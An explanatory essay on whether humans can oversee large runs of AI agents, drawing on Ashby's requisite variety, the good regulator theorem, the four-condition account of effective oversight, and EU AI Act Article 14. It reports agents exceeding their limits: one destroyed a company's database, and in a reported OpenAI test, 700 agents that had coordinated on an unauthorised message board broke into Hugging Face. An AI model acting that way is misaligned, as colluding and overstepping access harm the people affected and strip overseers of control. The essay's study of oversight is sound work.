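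A regulator needs enough responses and also has to know which one to use. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and the movements of each have a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers can send the general 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and the general can dictate 360,000 bits of orders. The general therefore learns less than 6% of what the enemy does, and could respond to less than 4% of it even with perfect intelligence. Anthropic's engineers are in a similar position, because they could read less than a tenth of what their agents write.

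### Differences that do not matter

The calculation assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In real runs, the outcomes often don't differ in any way that matters to the goal. If the programmer cares only whether each customer pays once, it doesn't matter if an agent names a file badly or chooses a slower way to sort the orders.

Ashby allows for this. If each outcome appears *k* times under each response, the limit becomes:

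variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − log₂ *k* − variety of responses

Suppose that under each button, four of the eight problems end with customers paying once and four with customers paying twice. Then *k* is 4, which lowers the limit by 2 bits, to 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 bits, or a single outcome. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short explanation of the principle, calls this reduction "buffering". Two buttons may be enough for complete control, as long as each problem has at least one button that leads to the right result.

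A supervisor can add buffering deliberately. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell blocks blows and bites alike, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. Restricted permissions work like the shell. At PocketOS, a token that couldn't delete anything would have worked this way. But an agent that can do nothing unexpected can't find a repair that its supervisor hasn't thought of.

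Disturbances may also have less variety than they seem to. One script converted all 9,000 copied prices, so a mistake in its tax rule makes them all wrong together, and correcting the rule fixes them all. If each price could be right or wrong independently, there would be 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Ashby calls this reduction in variety a constraint and thinks that finding one is often a regulator's only hope when the system is very large.

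So a person needs only one response for each group of disturbances that can be treated the same way, but they have to know which differences between disturbances matter. A programmer who dismissed the remark about tax in the subscription move would not have realized until midnight that they weren't in control.

### Adding responses

A person can also increase the number of responses by building something that responds for them. Ashby imagines a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, up or down, which adds up to 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of decisions, the designer gets about 36 times as much regulation in a year as they put in. Similarly, twenty people might be unable to adjust the temperature in 2,000 rooms by hand, but able to maintain air conditioners that do it. A programmer who writes a standing instruction or sets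 up an AI reviewer does the same sort of thing.

The extra control must have a source, which for the thermostat is the water temperature it measures without its owner's help. Ashby recommends that the designer of such a machine remember this, but that its user forget it and feel like a worker with power tools. That is poor advice for someone supervising agents. Anyone can check a thermostat with a thermometer, but there may be no equally simple way to check an AI reviewer's judgement, and reviewers can make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

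A second person helps only if they decide independently. Two programmers who each have two buttons can produce four combinations, or 2 bits, which in the original table could reduce the minimum number of outcomes from four to two. If the second programmer always presses the same button as the first, the pair can still produce only two combinations.

One person can narrow down a huge number of possibilities by asking the right questions in sequence. Ashby calculates that someone asking one question a second could find a particular atom in the visible universe in just over four minutes, if each answer ruled out half of the remaining atoms. Similarly, a programmer who knows that one of 10,000 successive changes to the code introduced a fault can find that change with 14 tests, by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. But if each test has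 a 95% chance of giving the right answer, all 14 will be right only about 49% of the time. The method also works only for a fault that the programmer already knows about.

Nobody can reliably measure the variety of a real run, because it depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, warns that applying the law to human institutions is arguably "more art than science", and the same is true of AI agents. The law is a good reason to doubt that one person controls everything a large run does, but it can't show how much of the run they control.

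### Does a supervisor need a model of the run?

A related argument is that a person must have a model of a process to control it, and nobody can have a model of a run with millions of steps. People who make this argument usually cite the "good regulator" theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), but the theorem is narrower than the title suggests.

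In the theorem, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by how predictable the outcomes are, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the probability of each outcome, and a lower *H* is better. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system. The proof runs roughly as follows:

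1. Take a regulator whose outcomes are as predictable as possible.
2. Suppose that in some state it sometimes gives a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another.
3. Then it could make the likelier outcome likelier still by favouring the response that leads to it. This would lower the entropy, which contradicts the first step.
4. So in any one state, all of its responses lead to the same outcome. It can keep one of them and drop the rest without doing any worse.

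The "model" that remains is a rule that assigns a response to each state. It needn't include a description of how the system works. A program that pauses payments whenever charges outnumber paid orders has such a rule, but no information about the code that produces the charges.

The rule can even be trivial. If the programmer shuts down every run before it starts, the outcome is always the same and the entropy is zero. This makes the programmer an optimal regulator, though their model of the run is only an instruction to stop. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. The entropy is lower when every customer pays twice (zero) than when half pay twice and half pay once (1 bit).

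Critics therefore have good reason to call the title overstated. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that "model" has so many possible definitions that choosing the right one could make almost any such title true. They also allow for equally good regulators that are not models, but show that these are unnecessarily complicated. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* defends the mathematics but leaves aside what counts as a model, which is the question that matters for someone supervising agents. The theorem supports the conclusion that a supervisor has to tell apart situations that call for different responses, but it doesn't show that they have to understand the steps in between.

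### Responding to causes or to results

How well a supervisor can control a problem depends partly on when they learn about it. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the error it produces. When a cow's brain detects that the blood has cooled, it can make the body produce more heat. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can start warming itself before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call control by error "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because some error always has to occur first.

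A programmer who doesn't follow a run mostly controls it by correcting errors after they appear. They learn about the tax mistake when customers complain, whereas someone who had read about the tax rule could have prevented it. Correcting errors is still useful if the early ones are small because, as Ashby points out, small errors can provide the information needed to prevent large ones. This is why it helps to charge ten customers before charging 9,000. It doesn't help when the first error is a disaster, as it was at PocketOS.

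Good regulation can also hide a disturbance from anyone who looks only at the result, as the nightly refund script would hide the double charges. In one of Ashby's examples, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot can't tell whether it is windy.

### Managers do not follow everything either

The chief executive of a company with 50,000 employees can't follow what they all do, yet we usually regard that person as in control. Requisite variety therefore doesn't rule out control of something just because it is too large to follow.

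Ashby accepts a version of this conclusion. By the law of requisite variety, he argues, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said he had total control. One order can affect millions of people, but the person who gives it can't adapt it to each of their situations, so the people who carry it out have to. A chief executive can likewise choose a few results to control, such as spending and safety, and rely on employees to deal with the rest.

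The supervisor of a large run can do this too, but without some of the conditions that make it work in a company. Twenty accountants who misunderstand a new tax rule will probably do so in different ways, and some of them will notice the disagreement, whereas twenty copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Employees also work slowly enough for someone to object, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison.

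Agents may also coordinate in ways that nobody planned. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) describes a test by OpenAI in which 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. Instead, they exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A group of 700 employees would find it hard to conspire like this without one of them telling management.

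In other ways, managing people is harder than supervising agents. Software can record every command an agent runs, and a programmer can try the same agent a hundred times on a test copy of the shop. Nobody can do that with a new employee. Managers are also a low standard in some respects, since executives sometimes learn about a fraud only after it has ruined the company. The comparison shows that people can control important results without following the work, but it doesn't show that a particular supervisor of agents does.

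### Four conditions for effective oversight

What, then, does a supervisor need? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How the programmer might lack it |
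|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The stop button halts the lead agent but not its subagents |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk | They see the failed price test but don't know that the new company adds tax |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | They are too tired after a long night to keep their attention on the work |
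| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with suitable regard for other people's interests | Their bonus depends on finishing the move by midnight |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person can have epistemic access to a situation without knowing everything about it, as long as they know enough to achieve their purpose. A programmer can therefore oversee a run effectively without following every step, but only for the risks they know how to recognise and reduce. For example, they might have effective control over what customers pay but none over where customers' personal details end up.

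Measures that support one condition can undermine another. Holding supervisors accountable may make them more attentive. But if they have to write a report each time they overrule the system, they may let a doubtful decision stand because they can't explain their objection well enough. A programmer supervising agents normally has a conflict of interest, because they are responsible both for finishing the work and for catching its faults.

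Sterz and colleagues offer a definition without testing it, and they leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, so their four conditions are more useful for identifying why oversight would fail than for proving that it works. For example, if the stop button doesn't stop the subagents, training the supervisor won't help. Even if all four conditions appear to hold, somebody still has to test whether the supervisor catches faults.

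### Blame without control

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and criticised rules that require human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism this way: people accept some faulty outputs and overrule some good ones, and measures such as training or showing confidence scores have helped only sometimes. A rule that people can't fulfil may also do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. Green wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight.

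Sterz and colleagues reply that people have caught automated errors in some studies, and that oversight shouldn't be dismissed before defining what makes it effective. Green's criticism and this reply can both be right, because people are better at some oversight tasks than others. The paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, which is strong evidence for Green's criticism of approval prompts but little evidence about how well a person can test a finished repair.

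When oversight fails, the supervisor may also take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's comparison, the person protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the accident at Three Mile Island.

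Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Suppose PocketOS's agent had asked permission to delete a volume identified only by a long code, and a programmer had clicked "yes". The programmer would have had causal power without the knowledge to use it, and the company would have had a record of the approval. The programmer might still share responsibility for an earlier choice, such as giving the agent access to files that contained passwords.

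*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. People who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than people who had a choice. These findings are about how participants saw their own role, so they don't show whether others would blame them. But if supervisors stop feeling responsible because they can't change anything, they have less reason to stay attentive.

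### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that repairs an online shop's payment code probably isn't one of them, but AI used in hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement can be. The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the current text. Companies must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

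- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

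A person does not need to read everything a system produces in order to control it. But a large team of agents can be difficult to override or halt safely, since they may act within seconds and be halfway through a job when they stop.

Sterz and colleagues find that most of the requirements correspond to causal power, epistemic access or self-control, but that little in the law corresponds to fitting intentions. They also criticise the article's uneven detail, since it specifies a stop button but leaves "properly understand" vague, and mentions the system's output but not its input.

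Much therefore depends on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a hiring system has an override button, but only an experiment would show whether recruiters use it when the system rejects a good applicant. Green's criticism suggests that the checklist and the experiment could give opposite results.

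These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, *Article 14* applies from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that delays in technical standards and national supervision had made compliance more of a burden than expected.

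### Fewer agents, better jobs or broader rules

People who agree that nobody can follow a large run still disagree about what to do. Davenport wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. He argues that agents need a person in the loop, and that this is possible only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more, he says, no person or group of people could keep track of what the agents are doing.

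The figure is an estimate, but it is close to the two to four sessions that most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran. A cap has the advantage of not depending on AI reviewers. Davenport contrasts his view with that of researchers at Google DeepMind, who count on agents to monitor one another but admit that getting them to do so is an important unsolved problem.

However, the number of agents is a crude measure of danger. A cap of ten would have allowed the single agent that destroyed PocketOS's database, but prohibited the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can check a proof without following the agents that found it, but this doesn't show whether the agents accessed the data of a researcher who was close to a solution. Davenport notes that OpenAI couldn't rule this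 out, so the example partly supports his concern. Limiting how many agents may reach the internet or live systems would address the danger more directly than limiting the total.

Others would keep the agents and redesign the work around the person who oversees them, for example with the breaks, rotation and practice that Mitchell and colleagues propose. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to the job itself. People should see their contribution as meaningful, be able to master the work, and have stimulating tasks and some autonomy. This might help with self-control and intentions, which a better stop button can't improve. But even a motivated, well-rested person can't read everything, so there is still a need to limit or filter what reaches them.

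A third approach would have people write policies instead of approving individual actions. Software and AI reviewers would apply the policies, and people would handle only the exceptions. In Ashby's terms, the supervisor becomes the mechanic who maintains the air conditioners instead of adjusting every room. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) links this change to companies' plans to deploy thousands of agents. Claude Code's auto mode already works partly this way.

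This is the only one of the three approaches that could work with thousands of agents, but it relies most on software recognising exceptions. In the subscription move, the programmer could have told the payment system to hold any charge higher than the customer's previous one. That rule would have stopped the overcharging at midnight even if nobody had thought about tax. It would not have caught a price that was too low, or the copy of the customers' details on the test server.
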